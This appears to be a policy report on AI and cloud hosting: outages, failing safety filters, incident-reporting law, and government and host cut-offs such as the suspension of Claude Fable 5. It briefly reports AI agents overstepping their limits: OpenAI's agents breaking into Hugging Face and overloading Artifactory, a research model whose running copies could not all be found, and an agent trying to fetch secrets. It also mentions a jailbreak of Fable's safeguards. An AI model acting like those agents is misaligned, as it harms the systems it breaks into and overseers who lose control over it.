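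Monitoring can fail along with the service it protects. The Microsoft outage also affected Defender, which companies use to detect attacks, and Purview, which helps them control sensitive data (Business Standard, 2026). During the London outage, Google warned that customers might be unable to log in to its Security Operations service, according to HuffPost Greece's *Σημαντικά προβλήματα στο Google Cloud σε χώρες της Δυτικής Ευρώπης*. If an AI agent had kept running on another cloud then, the staff responsible for it might not have been able to see what it was doing. An outage can also hide the misconduct that caused it, as when OpenAI's agents overloaded Artifactory.

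A harder design question is what a service should do when its safety filter doesn't respond. If the filter fails closed, the service blocks every request until the filter recovers. If it fails open, the service lets every request through unchecked, which gives attackers a good reason to overload the filter. Suppose a model and its filter each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. Users lose the service for about 86 minutes a month if the filter fails closed. Failing open cuts that to about 43 minutes, but the model runs without protection for about another 43.

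Whether a service should block output when its safety filter fails depends on what happens when the service stops. If the filter that checks Tarn's doses fails, the system should probably block the letters, since a doctor can write one by hand. Blocking is riskier for a chatbot that people in crisis turn to at night. A host can reduce the risk by keeping a simpler backup filter ready, or by allowing only low-risk functions until the main filter is working again.

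Deciding in advance how a system should fail doesn't guarantee that it will fail that way. AWS's support site checks each user's account through a separate system, and AWS had designed the site to skip this check if that system didn't respond. In October 2025 the system responded with invalid data. The site treated the data as genuine and locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A safety classifier that wrongly scored every prompt as harmless would have the opposite effect and let harmful prompts through, possibly without anyone noticing.

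Staff may also switch off a safeguard to get a service running again. Later in the same outage, AWS's automatic health checks began removing working equipment from service. Engineers disabled the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped. That was sensible for network equipment, but disabling a safety filter that blocks too much would remove the protection as well as restore the service, so a company should decide beforehand who may do it.

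### Using more than one cloud

InfoQ (2025) reported that after the October 2025 outage, AWS customers debated whether to spread their systems over several regions or leave the public cloud. Another option is to use two cloud companies. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both will be down at once for less than three seconds a month.

Outages at AWS and Azure give some support to the idea of using more than one cloud provider. Azure had an eight-hour outage the week after AWS's, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*, so a customer able to switch between the two would have had a working cloud both times. The article quotes the head of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, who called the two failures a reason to diversify. Civo would gain customers if people took that advice.

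In practice, the two copies of a system are rarely independent. After the London outage, Scott Dawson of the payments company DECTA UK asked how many banks know whether their main and backup suppliers use the same Google infrastructure. An investor quoted in Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026) made the same point about applications. A hospital that switched from Copilot to Claude on 12 November would still have had no access to its Microsoft email.

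Regions of a single cloud can share weaknesses as well. In October 2025, some customers couldn't log in to AWS's management console in regions outside Virginia because the login depended on Virginia. Moving work elsewhere can also spread a failure. In London, systems that moved out of the failed zone overloaded the two healthy ones, and some customers who had prepared a backup found no capacity for it. At Microsoft, the extra load that triggered the bug came from a measure meant to improve resilience.

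The cost depends on how much the customer duplicates. Keeping a second copy of Tarn's weights and registry in another country is cheap because it needs only storage, and it would have protected a developer whose only data centre was in Bahrain. Keeping idle accelerators as a backup is expensive. A developer could rent them only when needed, but it would then be competing with other customers for the same chips. The hospital has even less choice, because it holds no weights and can move to another cloud only if Tarn's developer offers the model there. Before switching to a different model, the hospital would have to test it on discharge letters.

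Each additional cloud also gives attackers another place to look for the weights and the patients' notes. The developer has to manage a second set of accounts and permissions, and the software that switches between clouds needs credentials for both. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that stolen credentials can be enough to get in. A host watching for misuse also sees less of the work when it is spread across several hosts.

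For a small developer, a tested backup of the weights and data in a distant region is probably worth having before a second live cloud. The hospital needs a way to write discharge letters without Tarn, and should practise it. A second live cloud makes more sense for a service whose users could be harmed within hours of an outage, provided the developer regularly tests switching between clouds and protects both copies equally well.

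## What does the law require on security and continuity?

A cloud provider that misses the uptime target in its contract usually owes the customer only a discount. The law adds duties that the contract can't remove, such as taking precautions against attacks and reporting serious incidents to a regulator, sometimes within 24 hours. Different laws bind cloud providers, the banks that rent from them, AI developers and buyers of American chips. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for ordinary computing, so it is often unclear how they apply to the theft of model weights.

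### Cloud providers in the European Union

The EU's main cybersecurity law is the NIS2 directive of 2022. It covers organisations such as hospitals and energy companies, as well as cloud providers, data centres and managed service providers, which run other companies' IT systems. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover are generally exempt. Member states had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, but many were late. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets the detailed rules for hosts and applies directly in every member state.

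A provider must assess its risks, control access to its systems, install security updates, test its defences and prepare for fires and power failures. For some requirements, it may instead explain in writing why they are inappropriate or not feasible. The regulation has no special rule for model weights, so two providers could assess the same risk and guard the weights quite differently.

The thresholds for reporting an incident are more precise:

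| What happened | When a cloud provider must report it |
|---|---|
| The service was completely unavailable | After more than 30 minutes |
| The service was partly unavailable | After more than an hour, if this affected over 5% of its EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller |
| A suspected attack compromised data related to the service | Always |
| Something else compromised such data | If this affected over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller |
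| The provider lost money | If direct losses could exceed €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower |
| People were in danger | If the incident could cause a death or considerable damage to someone's health |

The million-user limit matters only for a service with more than 20 million EU users, because 5% of a smaller user base is less than a million. The count includes people who use the service through a business customer, so a hospital's doctors count as well as the hospital.

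Under the EU thresholds, a service is partly unavailable if it is considerably slower than usual, but Bedrock's SLA doesn't count slowdowns as downtime. A regulator may therefore hear about failures for which customers get no credit. For example, the partial Claude failure of 16 June 2026 would count as less than 12 minutes of downtime by Bedrock's method. But it lasted almost two hours, so it would have been reportable under the EU thresholds if the service was covered and more than 5% of its EU users had trouble.

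The health criterion could apply to Tarn, the fictional model that writes discharge letters, if an outage kept a ward from sending urgent instructions. But the European Commission doesn't require providers to collect information they can't access. A host that knows only that a customer is sending requests would not have to find out whether a patient was harmed.

Under NIS2, a provider must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of that notification. A provider counts as aware once an initial assessment has made it reasonably certain that such an incident has occurred. A tip from a customer or a journalist doesn't start the deadlines, but the provider must look into it promptly. This spares companies from reporting every false alarm, but it also gives those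 that investigate slowly more time to report. The largest providers face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the regulation, the theft of trade secrets is a significant incident only if the secrets belong to the provider. The theft of a customer's weights would count only if they qualify as compromised data "related to the provision of" the cloud service. They probably do if the thief broke into the provider's storage system. If the thief used a password the customer leaked, the provider could argue that its service worked as designed and that the incident was the customer's.

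### Cloud providers and data centres in the United Kingdom

British rules have covered cloud services since 2018. A provider must report an incident with a substantial impact to the Information Commissioner within 72 hours. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would widen these rules, was close to becoming law in early December 2026. According to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the House of Commons passed it on 16 June 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords will take up the bill again on 7 December. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* explains that even after the bill becomes law, many duties will not apply until secondary legislation is in place.

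The bill adopts the EU's 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines. It also covers significant breaches that haven't yet disrupted a service, such as when an intruder has gained access but done nothing. After sending its full report, a cloud provider, managed service provider or data centre operator would have to work out which customers the incident had probably harmed, tell them about it and keep them informed.

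Data centres would come under the rules for the first time, with the telecoms regulator Ofcom in charge. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the threshold as 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the building only for itself. One megawatt can power roughly 1,000 H100s. The higher threshold would apply to an AI laboratory that runs a data centre only for its own use, but a cluster for frontier training would exceed both. Microsoft has asked Parliament to exclude data centres that only support a cloud service, since a cloud company might otherwise have to report the same incident as both a data centre operator and a cloud provider.

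After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the UK government added a clause on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the amendment to 19 October and says it is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen. Readers disagree about how much power the clause gives. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

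Miller, in *Cyber security*, argues that the clause is too weak. It applies when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and Miller objects that many companies never had such oversight. Miller's own firm caught one of its agents trying to fetch secrets from live systems. The firm's defences stopped the agent, so there was no incident, and reporting such a near miss would be voluntary. Miller works for an AI security company and would benefit from stricter rules. But Miller also reports that when an MP asked for an example of a case the clause would cover, the minister said the answer might have to come by letter. The scope of the power will probably depend on the secondary legislation.

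The government rejected a further amendment for a "kill switch" that would have let the state intervene when an AI model malfunctions or someone turns it into a weapon. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

### Clouds that serve finance

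Financial regulators worry that one failed supplier could stop many banks at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, addresses this by making banks, insurers and other financial firms responsible for the technology they rent, and by letting EU supervisors directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical.

A bank must report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. This applies even if its cloud provider was entirely at fault. The bank therefore needs a contract that requires the provider to supply the facts quickly.

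Supervisors can demand information from a critical provider, inspect it and recommend changes. They can fine a provider up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. The recommendations aren't binding, but as a last resort a national authority can make banks stop using the service.

UA.News' *EU may extend financial oversight to AI companies* reports that the list has 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None specialises in AI, so OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December indicated that this would probably change. An official at Ireland's central bank called the change only a matter of time. Until then, a bank that buys Claude through AWS has a supervised host between it and the developer, unlike a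 bank that buys directly from Anthropic.

The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover local companies of Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Five more followed on 17 November, none of them an AI developer, according to Wraight (2026) in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. In January the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, had recommended designating critical AI and cloud providers. It welcomed the July designations but thought that specific AI firms might also need to be designated, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

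Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Incident Reporting* rule, a designated company must describe an incident to the regulators and to the affected customer firms "as soon as is practicable". The rule covers only services whose failure could threaten the financial system, so it would not normally apply to an outage on a cluster that a laboratory rents for training.

Both regimes cover whether a service keeps working, so a cloud provider could meet every requirement described here while reliably serving a model that helps people commit fraud.

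### AI developers

Laws on frontier AI place the duty to protect weights on the company that develops the model. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must adequately secure the model and its infrastructure and report serious incidents promptly, as TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* summarises. "Provider" means the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, so a cloud company doesn't become the provider by storing the weights.

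The developer's security duty extends to physical infrastructure it may not own. If the weights are stored in a rented building with poor physical security, the developer is responsible to the EU's AI Office, although only the host can fix the problem. The developer has to obtain the protection through its contract, and a small developer may have little power to negotiate with a hyperscaler. A company such as Google, which develops frontier models and hosts them itself, has the duties of both developer and host.

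The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way to show compliance with the act. Developers that sign must state which attackers they aim to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. This minimum is close to level 3 on RAND's scale. They also agree to encrypt stored weights, restrict who can use them and keep a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy. Such a register might have helped OpenAI in July, when it struggled to find every running version of its research model.

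The code exempts a model from the security commitments if anyone can already download a more capable one, and it ends the protections when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Both exceptions make sense because a thief would have little or nothing to gain in these cases.

Signatories to the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of its weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. The AI Act requires only that serious incidents be reported "without undue delay", and its definition of a serious incident lists harms such as deaths and the disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that a theft is not a serious incident until someone misuses the weights.

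California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar weakness. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so that provision would not require a developer to report a spy who copied a frontier model and kept it for a year without using it to hurt anyone.

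New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to report theft of weights if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Lawmakers then rewrote the act to follow California's more closely, so a theft that has hurt nobody probably doesn't have to be reported in New York either. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. To verify that rented storage is protected, an auditor would probably need evidence from the host, and the developer can promise that evidence only if its contract with the host allows it.

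### American chips and American incidents

Some data centres have to meet security conditions to get advanced American chips. In October 2024 BIS created a programme that lets approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* describes the original requirements. Applicants could have to explain how they control access to the building and the machines, and submit plans for cybersecurity, logging and monitoring. Four US departments would judge each application, and the data centre's own government had to give assurances about how it would use the technology. US officials could inspect approved sites, which would have to report twice a year on their chip stock, their customers and what those customers used the computing power for.

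That is more detailed than anything NIS2 asks of a host, but only companies that want the faster route to American chips have to accept it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also makes physical security a condition for exporting chips such as the H200 to China. Besides the customer checks, an application must list the buyer's physical security measures and state that the facility will limit how its customers rent the chips for training and inference. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, but it checks their performance, not the security of the building receiving them.

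These conditions are meant to keep chips and computing power away from the wrong users. As a side effect, guards and access logs will make it harder to steal a customer's weights. The only export control aimed at weights themselves was part of the AI Diffusion Rule and ended with it.

The United States has been slow to introduce a general duty to report cyberattacks. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, would require covered organizations to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty depends on a final rule from CISA, which published a draft in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. Until a final rule takes effect, no host has to meet the reporting deadlines. The act also concerns cyberattacks, so even a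 long cloud outage would not fall under it if the cause were a software bug.

### A theft and a six-hour outage

Suppose a large American developer keeps the weights of a frontier model on a cluster near Frankfurt, rented from a German cloud provider. The developer sells the model in the EU and has signed the code of practice. At 09:00 on Monday 14 December 2026, the provider becomes reasonably certain that an intruder has used one of its administrators' accounts to copy the weights. At noon the provider's whole cloud service fails and stays down until 18:00. The provider tells the developer about the theft at 15:00.

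| Who reports | To whom | By when | Under which law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider, about the theft | Germany's cybersecurity agency | Tuesday 09:00, then Thursday 09:00 | NIS2 |
| Cloud provider, about the outage | The same agency | About 12:30 on Tuesday, then on Thursday | NIS2 |
| Cloud provider, about the theft | The developer | No fixed deadline | Mainly the contract |
| Developer, about the theft | The EU's AI Office | Saturday 19 December | Code of practice |
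| Developer, about the theft | California's emergency office | 15 days, but only if it led to death or injury | SB 53 |
| A bank that relied on the service | Its financial regulator | Four hours after classifying the outage as major, and by noon on Tuesday at the latest | DORA |

New York and Illinois don't appear because their laws take effect about two weeks too late. If the intruder caused the outage, the provider could presumably treat the two events as one incident.

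The duty to report the outage depends heavily on how much of the service fails. If only the developer's cluster goes down, the cloud service as a whole is still available, and a single customer is unlikely to amount to 5% of its users. The provider might then not have to report the outage, even though a frontier model was offline for six hours. If the provider rents space in someone else's building and the building loses power, the building's operator must report the failure if it limits the operator's service for more than an hour, however few customers it affects.

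The third row of the table is the weakest part of the arrangement. NIS2 gives the provider 24 hours to warn the government, but requires it to tell customers only "where appropriate", and only about incidents likely to disrupt their service. A thief can copy a model without disrupting the service, so the provider may not have to tell the developer. But the developer is best able to judge how dangerous the stolen model is, and its own reporting deadline starts only when it learns of the theft. If the provider waited two weeks to tell the developer, the AI Office might hear nothing from the developer until the new year.

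The UK bill would help by requiring hosts to tell affected customers. But that duty begins after the full report, so a customer might still wait about three days. A developer can get a shorter deadline by writing one into its contract.

None of the reports in the table would go to other hosts. The thief needs a large cluster to run the model at scale, and may try to rent one from one of them. A host generally can't recognise a particular model on its machines, but it could at least question new customers more carefully if it knew about the theft.

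If the same thief took Tarn, the AI laws would not apply, because its training was far below every threshold. European data protection law would apply if the thief also copied the hospital notes, so patients' records have firmer legal protection than the weights of the model trained on them. The company responsible for the notes would have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, and a host that only stored them would have to inform that company without undue delay.

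### Model API services and MLOps vendors

Whether NIS2 covers a model API service depends on the meaning of "cloud computing service". Springlex (2024), an unofficial copy of the implementing regulation, defines this as a service that lets customers administer computing resources on demand and gives them broad remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool" of shared resources. This definition plainly covers rented servers.

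A model API is harder to classify. Its customers share a pool of accelerators that expands and shrinks with demand, and NIS2's preamble counts software and applications as computing resources, but someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer doesn't administer anything. Bedrock is probably covered, because AWS sells it as part of a cloud. The case for covering a developer's own API is weaker, but coverage still seems the better reading, because its customers also obtain as much computing as they need without asking anyone. Until a regulator or court settles this, a provider could argue that its API isn't covered and that it doesn't have to report an outage.

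An MLOps vendor's security and continuity obligations depend on who runs the software. A vendor that hosts experiment tracking or a model registry on its own machines looks like a cloud provider. One that operates a customer's systems remotely may be a managed service provider, and the European Commission applies the same outage thresholds to both. If a company installs MLflow or Artifactory on its own servers, the vendor provides no service that could go down, so neither category fits.

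Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, fills part of that gap. Since September 2026, companies that sell software in the EU have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it. If OpenAI's agents had attacked Artifactory in October instead of June, JFrog would probably have had to give such a warning. Open-source software that nobody sells is largely exempt, although many machine-learning teams depend on it.

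An MLOps start-up with 30 employees might also be exempt from NIS2 because of its size, even if it stores weights for hundreds of developers. Larger companies that NIS2 covers must put security terms in their contracts with direct suppliers, so those terms would bind the start-up if it supplied one of these companies. The terms apply only to direct suppliers and do not protect a customer such as Tarn's developer, which may itself be exempt.

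The UK bill addresses this more directly. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* explains that regulators could designate any supplier as critical if its failure would significantly affect the economy or daily life. The government's examples include companies that provide diagnostics to the National Health Service, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. A registry that controlled which version of a medical model ran in most British hospitals might qualify, however few people it employed. But a regulator would have to know that the hospitals depended on it, and the hospitals themselves may never have heard of the vendor.

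## When have hosts cut customers off, and on whose decision?

Laws on continuity mostly deal with unintended failures, but a host can also cut a customer off deliberately. Sometimes the host decides by itself, and sometimes a government orders or pressures it to act. The largest cut-off of an AI model so far came in June 2026, when a US order about foreign users led Anthropic to switch off two Claude models for all users worldwide.

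### Hosts enforcing their own terms

In January 2021, a few days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump. AWS told Parler that AWS had reported 98 posts encouraging violence over several weeks, and that Parler seemed unable to remove such posts reliably. AWS gave about a day's notice and promised to preserve Parler's data so that the company could move it elsewhere.

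Parler sued, arguing among other things that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. A federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, because the contract also let AWS act immediately against a customer that broke its rules. Parler returned about five weeks later on another company's servers.

AWS had few options milder than suspension, because it rented out the machines while Parler ran the software that stored and displayed the posts. AWS could complain to Parler about a post, but the step it could take without Parler's help was to suspend Parler's account, which also cut off users who had broken no rule.

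Microsoft imposed a narrower cutoff in September 2025. The Guardian had reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. After a review of about six weeks, the company disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry and left the ministry's other services running, including cybersecurity.

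Microsoft did this without reading the customer's files. It relied on its own business records, which supported parts of the Guardian's account. An earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that the ministry was breaking Microsoft's terms, so the company apparently needed the journalists' reporting to know where to look. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers soon after the August article. If so, the cut-off deprived the unit of a supplier but didn't end the surveillance.

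### Sanctions and a prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's investigations of Israel. The sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to him. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

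Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Its statement doesn't make clear whether Microsoft or the court switched off the account. Either way, the decision that mattered was the US government's. The government didn't need to send Microsoft an order about this customer, because general sanctions law and the penalties for breaking it were enough.

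A model API depends on the same kind of account as Khan's email, though the email wasn't an AI service. The case also shows that a host can cut off a single person when the law names that person and the account is in their name.

### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted partners.

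Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next few days from unnamed sources on both sides. On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found in Fable. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. An official said the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

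The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to notify a single company privately that it now needs an export licence. The letter required a licence to send either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", as quoted by News Times (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

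The order didn't forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic disabled them for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An account may contain a billing address and a payment card, but neither shows a user's citizenship. US export rules don't count lawful residents as foreign persons, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, so Anthropic would have needed to know users' immigration status too. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

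Customers who built Fable into their products made sorting harder still. Suppose the developer of Tarn, the discharge-letter model, had used Fable through Bedrock to check each letter for wrong doses. Whether a request was lawful might then have depended on the citizenship of the doctor who wrote the notes. Only the hospital was likely to know the doctor's citizenship, because Anthropic dealt with AWS, AWS with the developer, and the developer with the hospital. National Law Review warned companies that the restriction could cover such indirect use through an API as well as direct logins.

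### What Amazon told the government

Amazon sells access to Claude through Bedrock and is also a major investor in Anthropic. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (Arab News, 2026), a Reuters report, cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied this. It said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

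The evidence for Amazon's research is stronger than the evidence for Jassy's part in passing it on. Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's reason for doing the tests is less clear. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes a Politico report in which an unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If that is right, Amazon was responding to the government and didn't start the affair.

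Commerce also disputes how much Amazon's warning mattered. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control bureau, BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, and said another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had made the assessment.

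Amazon's researchers found the bypass by writing prompts, as any skilled customer could have done. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Amazon used what it could see as a host, or that it suspended Fable on Bedrock before Anthropic asked it to. Amazon's influence seems to have come from officials' trust in a large cloud company. That trust can serve the public when a host finds a real danger, but Anthropic had no formal chance to answer the report before officials acted on it.

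### How serious was the jailbreak?

The administration argued that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use the hacking abilities that the safeguards were meant to block. White House adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass. He said officials imposed the export control reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials told Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Nolan also describes a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used the bypass. Semafor could not learn what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had never mentioned this to the company.

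Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning that it unlocked a particular behaviour, whereas a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, although government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model immune to narrow jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

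Anthropic later tested the claim that Fable had revealed something special. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

These are the company's own tests, and it had a great deal of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The government hasn't published an analysis that would answer them.

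On the evidence available, Amazon's report didn't show that Fable gave attackers abilities they lacked. Officials may still have been right to worry, because a bypass that first produces harmless results may lead a skilled attacker to something worse, and the abilities behind Fable's filters were real. Within 18 days, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This gives some support to the officials who said the company could have fixed the problem, although the new classifier also flags harmless programming work more often.

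### Does answering a prompt count as an export?

Commerce's letter cited a law on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule on exports that might help military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the hacking abilities of Mythos-class models give the concern about military intelligence a factual basis. But it finds no precedent for turning that rule into a licence requirement for every foreign person, including citizens of allied countries.

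It is also doubtful that a user who sends a prompt receives an export. BIS had long told cloud companies that remote use of their services was not an export, advice that later complicated its November rule on rented chips. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the technology is "released". The *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that someone using Fable never sees its weights, design or source code.

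Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay notes that ordinary software is an awkward comparison for this argument. Programmers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a release.

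Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### The clouds, and the terms of return

The order was addressed to Anthropic, and the companies that resold Claude followed Anthropic's instructions. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), AWS announced late on Friday that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Bedrock had offered Fable from data centres in Virginia and, according to AWS, Stockholm. Hosting the model in Europe did not protect European customers, because an American developer controlled it. IsDown, a site that tracks service failures, lists the cut-off as a "minor" outage in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

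GitHub (2026) suspended Fable in every version of Copilot, its programming assistant, on the same day. All other Claude models stayed available there and on Bedrock, so customers did not lose service completely, but those that had designed their work around Fable still had to test a replacement. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals in the UK had been using the model before it became unavailable.

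Access returned in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of partners at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable remained off until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored it on its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. GitHub announced the same day that Fable was back in Copilot, according to a copy of its post on TraeAI (2026).

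Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US lifted the controls because Anthropic had committed to finding and addressing security risks, cooperating with the government on protocols for these and future models, and reporting malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also announced that it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and set aside computing power for government research.

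Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic doesn't keep its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no hearing or appeal. The full commitments are secret, so a customer can't judge how likely another suspension is. An executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models, but Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

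Customers had little recourse. The suspension lasted much longer than the failures that SLA credits are meant to cover, but it may have been too short to let customers end their contracts. Spencer Fane advises customers to negotiate specific terms for when a government takes a model offline, such as lower fees and help moving to another model.

### The Pentagon and the clouds that sell Claude

Three months before the Fable order, another part of the US government, the Defense Department, tried to remove Claude from military work. The department had wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its products removed within 180 days, according to National Law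 Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

Hegseth had first suggested that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. AWS, Microsoft and Google all have military contracts, so under that rule they might have had to drop Claude for every customer. But Amodei said the formal notice applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts.

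The three clouds adopted the narrow reading within days. QOSHE's *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026), a copy of an article in The Hill, quotes all three saying that other customers could keep using Claude. Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation first. AWS was helping customers move Pentagon work to other models on its platform. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* adds that Amazon kept offering Claude through Bedrock and GovCloud, its service for government work.

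Here the companies could limit the cutoff to Pentagon work, because a contractor knows which of its projects are for the Pentagon. The cloud providers also had time to get legal advice and move customers' work, which nobody had on 12 June. They had a strong commercial interest in reading the notice narrowly, but its wording supported that reading.

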